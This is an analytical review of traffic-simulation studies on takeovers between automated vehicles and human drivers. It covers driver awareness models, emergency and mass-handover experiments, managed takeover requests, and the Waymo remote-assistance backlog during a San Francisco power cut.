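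Calvert and colleagues decided against modelling inattention as a separate task because they could not tell how it would affect total demand after the takeover request. They argue that the high initial takeover demand "inadvertently captures a possible consequence of inattention". That demand may well produce a similar delay, but for a different reason. The simulated level 2 driver is attentive until the request causes an overload, whereas real drivers, according to their summary of the psychological research, are often already inattentive or distracted when the request arrives. A clearer or earlier request might solve most of an overload problem, but if drivers have stopped watching the road, the designer has to address the minutes before the request. The simulation cannot compare these two remedies.

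### Misjudged gaps and late reactions

Let E stand for lost awareness, or 1 minus awareness. In the 2020 experiments, Calvert and colleagues use it in three places:

perceived gap = (1 − E) × actual gap

perceived closing speed = (1 − E) × actual closing speed

reaction time = 0.6 s + 1.4 s × E

A driver with an awareness of 0.6 perceives 60% of the actual gap and 60% of the actual closing speed. Awareness never falls below 0.5 in this model, so a driver can underestimate each by at most half, and the longest reaction time is 1.3 seconds. The driver acts on the perceived situation only after the reaction time has passed.

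Underestimating the gap and underestimating the closing speed have opposite effects. The perceived gap is s in the car-following formula. When s is smaller, the car ahead seems too close, so the driver brakes earlier and harder. Underestimating the closing speed reduces d, the gap the driver wants, so the driver brakes later. In the example with a gap of 84 metres, the alert driver starts to brake once the closing speed passes 5.8 metres per second. A driver who underestimated only the closing speed, by 40%, would wait until it reached 9.7 metres per second.

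A driver who makes both errors brakes early. The 84-metre gap looks like 50.4 metres, and the driver wants 50 metres even when not closing in, so a closing speed of about 0.1 metres per second is enough to prompt braking. The error in the gap has the larger effect because it changes the whole ratio, whereas the error in closing speed changes only one term of d, and that term is zero when both cars are moving at the same speed. Van Lint and Calvert point out that the direction and size of these effects depend on the formula, so another car-following model might behave differently.

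They also suggest that misperception may be "a blessing in disguise", because a driver who thinks the car ahead is too close keeps a larger margin, which partly makes up for a slow reaction. In dense traffic, however, the same error means that takeovers alone can start congestion in the simulation. At headways shorter than about 2.4 seconds, a driver who has just taken over at 35 metres per second brakes even if the car ahead has not slowed down.

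Some evidence supports the underestimates themselves. Van Lint and Calvert cite research in which drivers judged gaps to be shorter than they were, particularly in front, and note that people find speed differences even harder to judge. Other studies found overestimates in certain conditions, such as driving at night. But van Lint and Calvert have "no empirical evidence" that overload makes these biases worse, an assumption the simulation depends on.

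Punzo and colleagues have since tested a related idea by fitting 800 versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and its relatives to 109 recorded sequences of real car-following. When they added perception errors that depend on awareness to their best basic model, the remaining error fell by 34%. This supports such errors, but they also added ten adjustable parameters, which generally makes any model easier to fit. The result also does not confirm the Delft assumption about the direction of the errors. In Punzo and colleagues' version, a loss of awareness can only increase the gap and speed difference that a driver perceives, whereas in the 2020 experiments it reduces them.

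The numbers in the reaction-time formula are uncertain too. Van Lint and Calvert had used 2 seconds as an equivalent of the 1.4 seconds and called it arbitrary. Calvert and colleagues introduce the 0.6 seconds as a physical lag, the time between a driver's decision and its first effect on the vehicle. In their results, however, they describe a value near 0.6 seconds as thinking time, without the physical delay of pressing a pedal, and concede that it may be too low. These descriptions cannot both be right, and a driver who needs time both to think and to move the pedal would presumably take longer than 0.6 seconds.

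### A takeover at a headway of 2.4 seconds

This example follows all the steps from mental workload to driving behaviour for a driver who receives a takeover request at 35 metres per second, 84 metres behind the next car. The driver has standard capacity and drives manually from the moment of the request, so no discount for automation applies.

Following has a demand of 0.56 and the takeover adds 1.2, so task saturation is 1.76. That is 0.96 above the level where overload begins to reduce awareness, and 80% of the way from there to the level where awareness reaches its minimum. Awareness can fall by at most 0.5, so it falls by 0.4, to 0.6. The reaction time is 0.6 seconds plus 0.4 times 1.4 seconds, or 1.16 seconds.

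For a manual driver at the same headway, car-following is the only task. Saturation is 0.56, awareness is 1.0 and the reaction time is 0.6 seconds. The 0.56-second difference in reaction time corresponds to about 20 metres of travel, nearly a quarter of the gap.

The effect wears off as the takeover demand declines. If the speed and headway stay the same, it does so as follows.

| Share of the adjustment period elapsed | Task saturation | Awareness | Reaction time | Perceived gap (actually 84 m) |
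|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 1.16 s | 50 m |
| 25% | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 s | 61 m |
| 50% | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.81 s | 71 m |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.64 s | 82 m |
| 80% and later | 0.80 or less | 1.00 | 0.60 s | 84 m |

If the car ahead brakes hard while the driver is still adjusting, the headway may shrink. Following then becomes more demanding, which reduces awareness further. A headway of 0.6 seconds immediately after the request would bring saturation to 2.0, where awareness is at its minimum and the reaction time is 1.3 seconds.

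Reaction time also depends on the driver's skill. At the moment of the takeover request, the driver in the example would react in 1.3 seconds with a capacity of 0.8 and in 0.99 seconds with a capacity of 1.2. This difference is more than half the delay that the takeover causes in a standard driver.

### The automation has no bad moments

The simulated automation uses the same IDM+ driving formula but leaves out the psychological part of the model. Calvert and colleagues assume that its computer never runs out of capacity and that its sensors measure gaps and speeds correctly. The automation reacts in 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 35 metres per second covers 3.5 metres. At the same speed, an alert manual driver covers 21 metres before responding, and a driver who has just taken over from the automation covers 41 metres.

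They acknowledge that real designs and sensors may be imperfect, and their general framework allows for sensor errors, but the experiments leave these out. The simulated automation therefore always perceives the car ahead correctly, unlike the cars in Florida and Tempe, which failed to recognise what was in front of them. It can still reach a limit and hand over control, but it always detects when it needs to. Real supervisors also have to catch failures that the automation does not detect, without a takeover request to alert them.

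The comparison between this automation and a human driver is therefore between an idealised machine and a deliberately imperfect person. That is reasonable for isolating how a takeover affects the person, but it would be a poor way to decide which of them drives better.

### Can task demands simply be added?

The example depends heavily on adding 0.56 to 1.2. Calvert and colleagues say it "is not correct" to assume that tasks are additive, and van Lint and Calvert had already called additivity a hypothesis that needed testing.

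Adding up the demands of separate tasks can count the same work twice. A driver who takes over has to look at the car ahead and judge how far away it is, which is also much of what following requires. Van Lint and Calvert recognise this problem for other manoeuvres and propose that the demand of a lane change should already include the car-following that happens during it. The same could apply to a takeover. Adding demands can also understate how much tasks interfere with each other. A driver cannot look at the road and a screen at the same time, however much mental capacity is left. Some extra tasks can even help, and van Lint and Calvert mention research suggesting that conversation may make a tired driver safer.

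Calvert and colleagues consider the assumption "not influential in the cases applied here", but it seems to matter when their own functions are applied to the example. If only the larger demand counted, saturation would be 1.2 instead of 1.76, awareness would be 0.83 and the reaction time would be 0.83 seconds. The takeover would then delay the driver by 0.23 seconds, or about 8 metres, which is less than half the effect in the example. They could have chosen a higher takeover demand to compensate, so the value 1.2 means little without the rule for combining it with other demands.

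In a follow-up, *A generic multi-scale framework for microscopic traffic simulation part II*, Calvert, Schakel and van Lint (2020) added a mechanism called anticipation reliance. Drivers facing potential overload rely more on what they expect the traffic to do, which lowers the demand of the driving task. In the takeover example, the demand of following could then drop below 0.56 just when the request arrives.

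## What happens when simulated drivers must take over

In their traffic paper, Calvert and colleagues test this simulated driver in two experiments. In the first, one automated car hands control to its driver during an emergency. In the second, every automated car on a busy road hands control to its driver at the same place, with no emergency.

### An emergency stop ahead

A level 2 car follows a large vehicle that blocks the view of the road ahead. Both are travelling at 35 metres per second. The large vehicle brakes to a standstill and moves off again within a second. The car behind cannot steer around it because a convoy fills the next lane and there is no hard shoulder, so a single-lane model is enough. The automation starts to brake. When the deceleration it needs reaches a critical level, it asks the driver to take over and hands over control at the same moment.

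Calvert and colleagues ran this simulation at three traffic flows, each with a different distance between vehicles. The table shows the shortest time to collision, their main safety measure, in each run.

| Flow (vehicles per hour) | Time headway | Automated car, driver takes over | Next car back, driven manually | Manual car directly behind the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s | 3.4 s | No run |
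| 1,200 | 3.0 s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s | No run |
| 1,500 | 2.4 s | Crash | Not reported | 1.5 s |

The 3.4 seconds belongs to the driver of the next car back, who was responding to the automated car and not to the vehicle making the emergency stop, so comparing it with 1.8 seconds doesn't show how much the takeover reduced the safety margin. The 1.7 seconds at the middle flow also belongs to the driver of the next car back. Calvert and colleagues repeated the emergency with manual drivers throughout only at 1,500 vehicles an hour, so the takeover can be compared with manual driving in the same position only at that flow. There, the manual driver stopped with 1.5 seconds to spare on this measure, while the driver who had to take over crashed.

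The emergency affects the two kinds of driver in opposite ways. At the lowest flow, the manual driver begins slightly inattentive because following at a 4-second gap demands little. As the gap closes, the task becomes harder, the driver's awareness rises and reaction time gets a little shorter. The driver who takes over must handle both the closing gap and the demand of the takeover, and becomes overloaded.

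This overload hardly differs between the three runs. Applying the functions in the previous section to the original headways gives a driver reaction time at the handover of 1.07 seconds at the lowest flow, 1.13 at the middle one and 1.16 at the highest. The distance to the vehicle ahead differs much more, falling from 140 metres in the safest run to 105 in the middle one and 84 in the one that ends in a crash.

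The slow reaction and short headway, to which Calvert and colleagues attribute the crash, can't fully explain it. When two vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind needs only enough room for the distance it travels before its driver reacts. Even with the longest reaction time in the model, 1.3 seconds, that distance is 46 metres, and the driver had 84 metres minus the length of the vehicle in front. Either the simulated driver braked less hard than the vehicle ahead, or the automation had already used up part of the margin before it handed over control. The paper doesn't specify how hard the lead vehicle braked or what counted as a critical deceleration, so we can't work out how much each contributed. The second possibility matters for design because engineers choose when the automation hands over control.

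The experiment also included no run in which the automation kept control. With its near-instant reactions and perfect perception, the simulated automation might well have stopped the car. In that case, the rule that made it hand over would have caused the crash. The experiment compares a takeover with manual driving, but an engineer deciding whether the automation should hand over at all would need to compare a takeover with continued automatic braking.

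The results cover only one kind of driver. Calvert and colleagues announce separate scenarios for high-, medium- and low-risk drivers, modelled on a driving-simulator study, but report no results by type. The runs also show only that the crash boundary lies somewhere between headways of 2.4 and 3 seconds. The simulation stops at the first collision, so it does not show what would have happened to the cars behind.

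### Every car hands over at the same place

For the second experiment, Calvert and colleagues raised the flow to 2,200 vehicles an hour and placed automated cars at random among manual ones. Each automated car handed control to its driver, again without warning, when it reached a certain point on the road, for example because the lane markings were missing there. They ran the simulation with automated cars making up 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the traffic. Later in each run, they reduced the flow to 900 vehicles an hour to let any congestion clear.

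This experiment has no obstacle in the road. In the 10% run, traffic flows freely until the first automated car hands control to its driver, who brakes sharply for a moment and then recovers. The paper describes this as caution by a driver who is unsure of the surroundings. In the model, the driver underestimates the gap to the car ahead.

This effect is strong under the model's settings. At 2,200 vehicles an hour and 35 metres per second, cars are 57 metres apart from front to front. If each is 5 metres long, the gap is 52 metres. The car-following formula gives a desired gap of 50 metres, so an alert driver has no reason to brake. A driver who has just received a takeover request has an awareness of about 0.56, so the gap looks like 29 metres. Although nothing ahead has changed, the formula then produces braking of nearly 6 metres per second squared, almost twice its comfortable rate.

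The next driver has only about 2 metres more than the desired gap. According to the same formula, an alert driver at that distance starts to brake once the car in front is about 0.4 metres per second slower. The first car brakes sharply enough to easily exceed that difference, so the second driver brakes too, and then the third. The slowdown moves backwards through the traffic as what engineers call a shockwave, and it also reaches automated cars that have not yet arrived at the handover point.

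Meanwhile, the first driver has recovered but cannot close the gap left by braking, because both that car and the one ahead are already travelling at their desired speed, which is also the maximum in the simulation. Calvert and colleagues observed this small, lasting increase in headway at every takeover. The road beyond the handover point therefore carries fewer vehicles than arrive at it.

Whether traffic can absorb the loss depends on how much room is left. With 5-metre cars, the formula permits at most about 2,290 vehicles an hour at this speed, so the simulated road was 96% full before anybody took over. Each following car could make up only about 0.07 seconds by closing up to the desired gap. If, for illustration, one takeover added half a second to the headway, about eight cars would have to close up completely to make up for it. With 10% automated cars, the next takeover comes ten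 cars later on average, but with 20% it comes five cars later, before the traffic has absorbed the previous one, which suggests why the effects of takeovers accumulate.

When 10% of the simulated cars were automated, Calvert and colleagues found a single minor shockwave. As that share rose, shockwaves became more frequent and more severe, and congestion covered more of the road. Plotted travel times over the first 2 kilometres, which take 57 seconds at full speed, also increased. Calvert and colleagues describe this increase without giving an average delay for any of the six runs.

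In this simulation, more automation mainly adds handovers. The automated cars keep the same desired time gap as the manual ones, so they do not increase the road's capacity. They react faster and perceive gaps correctly, which might dampen a shockwave as it travels back through cars that are still automated, but any benefit was too small to offset the additional takeovers. Calvert and colleagues did not run the same traffic mixes without a handover point, so its size is unknown.

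At lower flows, the experiment would probably have produced no congestion, because the misjudged gap alone causes braking only at headways below about 2.4 seconds, or flows above about 1,500 vehicles an hour.

Calvert and colleagues call the traffic results "purely indicative for the working of the framework" and say that they do not show the effects automated vehicles will have. They did not calibrate the model against traffic data, and they kept random variation to a minimum to make the effect of the takeover easy to see. They describe sharp braking as one possible reaction, which some drivers are known to have and which varies between drivers. They also suspect that more varied traffic could make the congestion worse.

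### Having control without time to use it

In everyday speech, a driver is in control once the car has handed over the brakes and steering. This is nominal control. Effective control also requires that the driver's actions can still change the outcome. The driver who crashed in the first experiment had nominal control from the moment of the request but almost certainly never had effective control.

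Calvert and colleagues had noticed the difference in their paper on the three real crashes. They found no gap in operational control there, but wrote that a vehicle can return that control to the driver "regardless if the driver is ready or not". Their summary table has a question mark beside the driver's operational control after a handover.

One reason for the question mark is that, for more than a second after the handover, the simulated driver responds to the traffic as it was before the latest changes. The automation has already given up its role by then, so it seems fair to call this a gap in operational control too, even though a log of who was driving would show none.

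The three flows also show that effective control doesn't depend on the driver alone. One driver stops safely with 140 metres of room, while a nearly identical driver with nearly the same reaction time crashes with 84. The time a driver has depends largely on the automation's following distance and the moment of the handover, which are both design decisions. A manufacturer would be wrong to blame the driver for the simulated crash, because the design didn't leave enough time to stop.

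A designer who knows that a handover at a headway of 2.4 seconds leaves too little time is a better candidate than the driver to satisfy the tracing requirement. The simulation cannot show whether a real designer would accept the responsibility, but if its numbers are realistic, it can make it harder for the designer to claim not to have known.

### How much the assumptions decide

Those numbers came largely from assumptions. Calvert and colleagues built the overload, the late reaction and the misjudged gap that causes the sharp braking into the model, so these are not findings about drivers. The simulation adds the consequences of those assumptions. With such drivers, a 2.4-second headway ends in a crash, and a moment's braking on a nearly full road can cause congestion.

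The congestion result depends on the researchers' choice to make drivers underestimate gaps and closing speeds. Their equations also allow overestimation. If the driver in the second experiment overestimated the gap by the same proportion, 52 metres would look like 75. The driver would then not brake on taking over, and the handovers would not start the shockwaves. Punzo and colleagues used overestimation when they fitted their model to recorded driving.

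The emergency result depends less on this choice. A driver who overestimated the gap would probably brake later, making a crash more likely. The model therefore gives more support to the argument that handovers can leave drivers without effective control than to the argument that they cause traffic jams.

Neither experiment gave drivers a warning period, although the general framework allows for one. Calvert and colleagues describe a takeover in which the driver may refocus on the road between the request and the transfer of control. Because the demand of a takeover fades with time in the model, a driver who received the request early enough would start driving with full awareness, and the effects in both experiments would mostly disappear. The warning time required depends on how long a driver needs to adjust, but they list no value for this among their settings.

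Many real drivers in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot seem to have had time to act but did not use it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed such crashes and estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. In 59, it was visible for at least 5 seconds. Yet in 82% of 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The simulated driver, by contrast, responds as soon as the model allows but has too little time left. An earlier takeover request might help in either case, but not when the automation fails to detect the hazard and so makes no request.

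### Level 2 cars with level 3 drivers

Calvert and colleagues label the automated cars level 2 in both experiments. Drivers of level 2 cars must supervise constantly, according to the SAE summary distributed by the education campaign PAVE (2026), so the simulated drivers should have been doing so before the handover.

The simulated drivers fit level 3 better than level 2. Calvert and colleagues write that the driver's mental demand during automated driving is irrelevant in the first experiment "due to the absence of a driving task", and they describe it as low in the second. With their discount for level 2, a driver at that headway would have a demand of about 0.55, which is enough for full awareness.

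But the handover does not fit level 3 as regulators now define it. Under the United Nations rules for level 3 lane-keeping systems, the driver has 10 seconds to respond before the car begins its own emergency manoeuvre. The simulated driver therefore combines the disengagement permitted at level 3 with the sudden handover possible at level 2. This is a useful worst case, but the results are not a prediction for either level.

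A 10-second warning would not necessarily prevent the congestion. *Traffic capacity constraints from level 3 control transitions* (Alms and Wagner, 2025) included one in a simulation calibrated to a motorway near Berlin. The simulated road still lost nearly 60% of its capacity when 85% of vehicles were automated and they all handed over control in the same place. During the warning, the automated cars increased their distance to the car ahead to make the takeover safer, which forced the traffic behind them to slow down.

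## Comparing rules for sharing control in traffic simulations

Giving a driver ten seconds of warning avoids the abrupt handover in the Delft experiments, but it can itself cause a traffic jam. Warning time is one part of a control-sharing strategy, a rule for who performs which driving task, when control passes between the human and the automated system, and what happens if the human does not respond. Simulations differ in which part of the strategy they change.

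| What the rule decides | What researchers enter | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the automation performs | Headways, reaction times and mental workload at each automation level | Speed, flow, travel time, short times to collision |
| Who may start a transition | Conditions or probabilities for switching; delay before a switch takes effect | Throughput, capacity, steadiness of the flow |
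| How much warning the driver gets | Warning time, response time, awareness after taking over | Capacity, short times to collision |
| Where handovers occur | Positions of the takeover requests | Capacity, travel time, distance driven automatically |
| What the vehicle does if nobody responds | Braking rate, stopping place | Average speed on the network, short times to collision |

Driver behaviour belongs in the middle column, so these simulations compare rules for a driver whom the researchers have already specified.

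### Drivers who switch cruise control off

Drivers can switch adaptive cruise control off whenever they like, and a simulation that ignores this may wrongly predict whether the system improves or worsens traffic flow. In *Traffic flow impacts of adaptive cruise control deactivation and (Re)activation*, Klunder, Li and Minderhoud (2009) checked their model's settings against data from a 2006 field test on Dutch roads, then simulated traffic with a larger share of equipped cars. The system increased throughput (the number of vehicles that get through in a given time) when simulated drivers could not switch it off, but reduced throughput when they could switch it off and on.

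Klunder and her co-authors also made the ordinary simulated drivers cooperative. People cooperate with other traffic more than adaptive cruise control does, so comparing the system with uncooperative drivers would have made it look better than it is.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling effects of cooperative adaptive cruise control deactivation on traffic flow characteristics*, found a more favourable result for cars that also exchange information wirelessly, which lets them follow one another more closely. In their simulation, either the driver or the system could end automatic control. The road's capacity rose with the share of equipped cars. But capacity was much lower where traffic merged than on an uninterrupted stretch, and whatever the share of equipped cars, fewer vehicles got through the merging section once a queue had formed.

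Deactivations occurred alongside congestion and uneven flow. Each probably contributes to the other, since the system switches off when traffic requires more braking or acceleration than it can provide, and the deactivation then disturbs the traffic behind.

Xiao and colleagues also criticise the settings of earlier simulations, most of which gave such cars a time gap of 0.5 seconds, shorter than most drivers choose. They cite a simulation in which replacing the assumed gaps with ones that drivers had chosen in a field test cut the capacity of a fully equipped lane by 13%, from 4,550 to 3,970 vehicles an hour. That loss does not include any effect of drivers switching the system off.

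Both simulations used fixed rules for switching. Silvia Varotto and colleagues at Delft studied how drivers switch. Their driving-simulator experiment, *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions*, showed that switching significantly changes how a car accelerates and follows the vehicle ahead, which could reduce the system's expected benefit to traffic. Varotto later used Fuller's theory to model the decision to switch. In this model, drivers switch the system off when they feel too much risk and override it with the accelerator when they feel too little. On real roads, drivers slowed down after switching off and sped up after overriding, changes that a fixed switching rule leaves out.

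Since then, research has moved on to takeovers in level 3 cars.

### Separate paths for the driver and the system

Lin Xiao also worked on a simulator for truck platoons, described in *Cross-Platform Simulation Architecture with application to truck platooning impact assessment* (Ladino, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). The team built it for ENSEMBLE, a European project to let trucks of different makes form platoons, and connected it to two existing traffic simulators so that both would use the same platooning rules. At every time step, a separate "authority transition" block determines whether the human or the automation controls each truck.

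The block first checks for events that force a decision, using parallel paths for the driver and the automated system. If a car cuts in close ahead of a truck, for example, the truck's driver may take over, and the event may also exceed what the automation can handle. Each path produces a decision, and a priority rule combines them.

If nothing forces a decision, the driver may still choose to turn the automation on or off, which the block treats as a random event. In its final layer, a driver who takes over begins manual control after a reaction time, and the automation then stays off for a minimum period.

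Separate paths for changes started by the driver and by the system are useful for studying human control because a record of "manual" and "automated" periods does not show who started each change. A driver who takes over by choice is probably watching the road already, but one who responds to a request may not be. A researcher could give these two drivers different reaction times, or disable the driver's path and measure how much the freedom to intervene reduces traffic flow.

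Ladino and colleagues did not run such a comparison. Their preliminary results show one platoon stopping and restarting and another adjusting to a car cutting in, which test how the trucks follow one another. They also don't say which of the two paths takes priority, which determines whether a driver can always overrule the automation. A random event is also a poor substitute for a driver's choice if drivers have reasons for switching, as Varotto's model implies.

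### More automation without handovers

In the Delft master's thesis *Transitioning to autonomous driving*, Poland (2024) varied which tasks the automation performs and left out transitions. The simulated road is a two-lane motorway with an on-ramp. The human drivers follow IDM+, with a workload model much like the one in the Delft experiments. Poland simulated nine traffic mixes, ranging from only level 0 cars to only level 3 cars.

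Adding level 1 and level 2 cars made congestion start sooner but made car-following less dangerous. Poland attributes both effects to the longer headways these cars keep. As the share of level 3 cars grew, mean speeds and flow increased and travel times fell.

The thesis also tested distractions inside the car and at the roadside. A higher mental workload made human driving more disruptive to traffic, and this effect shrank as automation increased.

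The level 3 result depends on leaving out takeovers. Poland makes no distinction between levels 3, 4 and 5, so the driver of a simulated level 3 car never has to take over. The benefits therefore assume that the automation never reaches a limit. Distraction also looks less harmful because a distracted person in a level 3 car never has to drive. Poland reasonably leaves takeovers to later work, since modelling them first requires a good model of the human driver.

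### What the warning does to traffic

The European project TransAID (Transition Areas for Infrastructure-Assisted Driving) modelled takeovers in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. Lücken, Mintsis and colleagues describe the sequence in *From Automated to Manual* (2019). The automation issues a takeover request and keeps driving, though it may slow down to widen the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the driver responds in time, they start driving with reduced awareness, which recovers at a steady rate. If not, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, braking at a constant rate until the driver intervenes or the car stops.

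In their main settings for level 3 drivers, the warning lasts 10 seconds and the average response takes 7. Awareness after the takeover averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.2 per second, so a typical driver is fully aware again after 2.5 seconds. Response times have a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, so if they follow a bell curve, about one driver in eight responds too late.

When this driver loses awareness, it makes random errors and may judge the gap ahead to be too long or too short, whereas the Delft driver always underestimates the gap and brakes. In the SUMO model, the automation itself causes much of the slowdown. The two models therefore give independent reasons to expect handovers to disturb traffic, and fixing one problem might leave the other.

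The disturbance grows along a line of cars. Suppose automated cars at 100 km/h each lengthen their time headway from 1.6 to 3.5 seconds. Each needs about 53 metres of extra space, and the second car has to fall back by its own 53 metres plus the first car's. If they all return to 100 km/h with the new headway, the fifth car is more than 260 metres behind where it would have been. In a simplified test with identical cars that widened their headways even further, Alms and Wagner found that the last car could avoid stopping completely only if the line had 32 cars or fewer.

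A longer warning doesn't necessarily remove the danger to the individual driver either. In *Safety effects of take-over requests on vehicle conflicts in realistic mixed traffic simulation*, Sekadakis, Oikonomou and Yannis modelled a real highway corridor in central Greece. Times to collision were longer when a higher share of cars was automated, but takeovers shortened them however much time the driver had to take over. Their summary does not give the size of this effect.

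### Spreading takeovers along the road

When a car approaches a stretch of road where it cannot drive itself, it must issue its takeover request early enough to stop if the driver does not respond. Lücken and colleagues calculate the shortest distance as follows:

distance = warning time × speed + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 100 km/h, with a 10-second warning and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car travels 278 metres during the warning and 129 while stopping, or about 406 metres in total. If every car drives itself for as long as possible, they all make their requests at about this point.

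In TransAID's alternative, a traffic management centre monitors approaching vehicles and sends takeover requests through roadside radio. Its algorithm groups consecutive automated cars and gives each one a different position for its request. It issues requests earlier when traffic is dense.

Lücken and colleagues tested this on a two-lane motorway carrying 3,234 vehicles an hour, 77% of its assumed capacity. They varied the proportions of manual cars, cars with automated speed control and cars that also steer themselves, and ran each combination ten times for a simulated hour. In the baseline, where cars requested takeovers without management, encounters with a time to collision below 3 seconds increased with the number of automated cars. With management, the number of these encounters stayed roughly constant. In one pair of runs, unmanaged takeovers caused a jam that lasted to the end of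 the hour, while managed traffic mostly flowed smoothly.

These safety counts should be treated with some caution because Lücken and colleagues had only partly succeeded in matching their simulated driver to about three minutes of recorded driving, and had not tested how the model behaved in critical situations.

Alms and Wagner later measured the benefit using the same algorithm and their simulated motorway near Berlin. They increased the traffic until the road reached capacity, repeating each test with 12 random arrangements of vehicles. Vans and lorries always made up 15% of the traffic, so the automated share was at most 85%.

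| Traffic and takeover rule | Maximum flow, both lanes (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|
| No automated cars | About 3,500 |
| 85% automated, takeovers at the end of the automated zone | About 1,450 |
| 85% automated, takeovers spread along the 5-kilometre zone | About 2,950 |
| 85% automated, right lane only, takeovers at the end of the zone | 847 |

By these figures, spreading the takeovers recovers about 1,500 vehicles an hour, or nearly three quarters of the loss. Elsewhere in the paper, Alms and Wagner put the gain at about 500 and at roughly 1,000, so spreading the takeovers clearly helps, but it is unclear by how much.

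The last row is based on an approved Mercedes system that drives at up to 95 km/h in the right lane and does not overtake. Its result should not be attributed to takeovers alone, because confining most of the traffic to one lane would reduce capacity even if nobody took over.

In a follow-up, *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving*, Alms and Wagner (2026) compared managed and unmanaged takeovers at equal traffic flow, so that fewer cars could not explain a difference in safety. Unmanaged takeovers produced more conflicts. These were most frequent when automated cars made up roughly 20% to 40% of traffic, and were more common between vehicles of different types than between vehicles of the same type. Automated cars do not change lanes while preparing for a takeover, so Alms and Wagner attribute the additional lane changes mainly to surrounding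 vehicles.

Most of these conflicts were probably mild. Alms and Wagner counted a conflict whenever the time to collision was 8 seconds or less, which includes a car 40 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second. Lücken and colleagues used a limit of 3 seconds. The 8-second limit is reasonable for detecting disturbed traffic but is a poor guide to how many people would crash.

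TransAID also simulated a way to prevent takeovers. Roadworks closed both main lanes of a city road, and temporary signs allowed cars into the bus lane. Lücken and colleagues assumed that 75% of automated cars would not understand the signs and would need their drivers to take over, and that a radio message about the open lane would reduce this to 25%. The message, combined with advice to leave larger gaps for merging, significantly reduced the number of dangerous encounters and hardly affected throughput. The researchers could not yet say how much of the improvement came from the larger gaps.

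In this case, control over the decision to enter the bus lane, which is tactical in Michon's scheme, has passed from the driver to the people who send the message.

All this requires the messages to arrive. Lücken and colleagues assumed they would, but when TransAID later simulated radio communication realistically, the traffic results changed. The project concluded that traffic management algorithms must allow for occasional lost messages.

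### When the driver does not respond

The simulations provide the least evidence about drivers who never respond. In their 2026 study, Alms and Wagner chose settings under which fewer than 3% of takeovers took longer than the 10-second warning. The minimum risk manoeuvres that followed lasted only about 1 to 3 seconds before the driver intervened. Alms and Wagner kept them brief to isolate the effects of successful takeovers. The capacity losses they report therefore come almost entirely from drivers who take over when prompted, and a driver who has fallen asleep would add to those losses.

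A car that stops in its lane may protect its occupants from driving on without control, but it blocks everybody behind. *Improving network performance with V2X services of dispatching take-over requests*, a TransAID presentation by Alms and Flötteröd, proposes assigning such a car a safe place to stop. They simulated a city road without traffic management, with takeover requests spread along it, and with both spread requests and assigned stopping places. Assigning a stopping place limits the consequences for others when a driver doesn't respond, but it doesn't give that driver any more control, and someone must have found a suitable place beforehand.

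Some level 4 cars ask for advice from a remote operator who assists several vehicles. Unlike a driver in the car, the operator may have a queue of vehicles waiting for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what happened to its driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation of their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park.

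A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten operators can each answer two requests a minute, and that the cars normally send 12 a minute, so every car gets a prompt answer. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the operators can still answer only 20, and the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

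The operators in this example have nominal control of every car in the queue but effective control only of the ones they can reach in time. Adding up the average number of requests per car would not reveal this problem, because one event causes all the requests, just as one missing lane marking causes every handover in the Delft motorway experiment.

In its account, Waymo does not give the number of requests the cars sent or how long they waited, or mention the mobile phone networks, which also failed according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from too few operators and how much, if any, from lost connections. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software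 failure in the cars.

More operators might not have been enough. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An operator who sees one car at a time may give it the right answer without knowing that another car has to move first. A traffic simulation of remote assistance would need to include the shared queue and these blockages as well as the time each answer takes.

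Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces delay partly by relying less on the confirmation requests, a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment. The change may well be right if the check rarely altered what a car did, but Waymo doesn't say in its account how often an operator disagreed with the car.

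### Delay, safety and a real chance to act

Large gaps between vehicles improve safety but increase delay. TransAID's researchers knew this before they ran their main tests. Slides from a workshop held by SIP-adus (2018), a Japanese research programme on automated driving, list five sets of assumptions that the project used in 225 simulated scenarios. Large gaps appear in both the pessimistic set for traffic efficiency and the optimistic set for safety. A simulation that reports only one of these measures can therefore make the same car look good or bad, depending on which one it reports.

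Spreading takeovers out improves both measures compared with leaving them all to the last moment, but it means drivers give up automated driving earlier. When Alms and Wagner compared different ways of timing the requests, average travel time varied by up to about 25%, and the quicker journeys generally involved less automated driving. The driver who takes over first may have several kilometres of suitable road ahead and see no reason for the request, because its purpose is to help traffic as a whole. Somebody has to decide how much one driver's convenience should count against that benefit.

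Letting drivers intervene can also reduce throughput. Klunder and her co-authors found better throughput when drivers could not switch cruise control off. This doesn't show that cars should lock drivers out, because a driver may see something the system has missed, such as a child near the road, and throughput doesn't measure the benefit of being able to respond.

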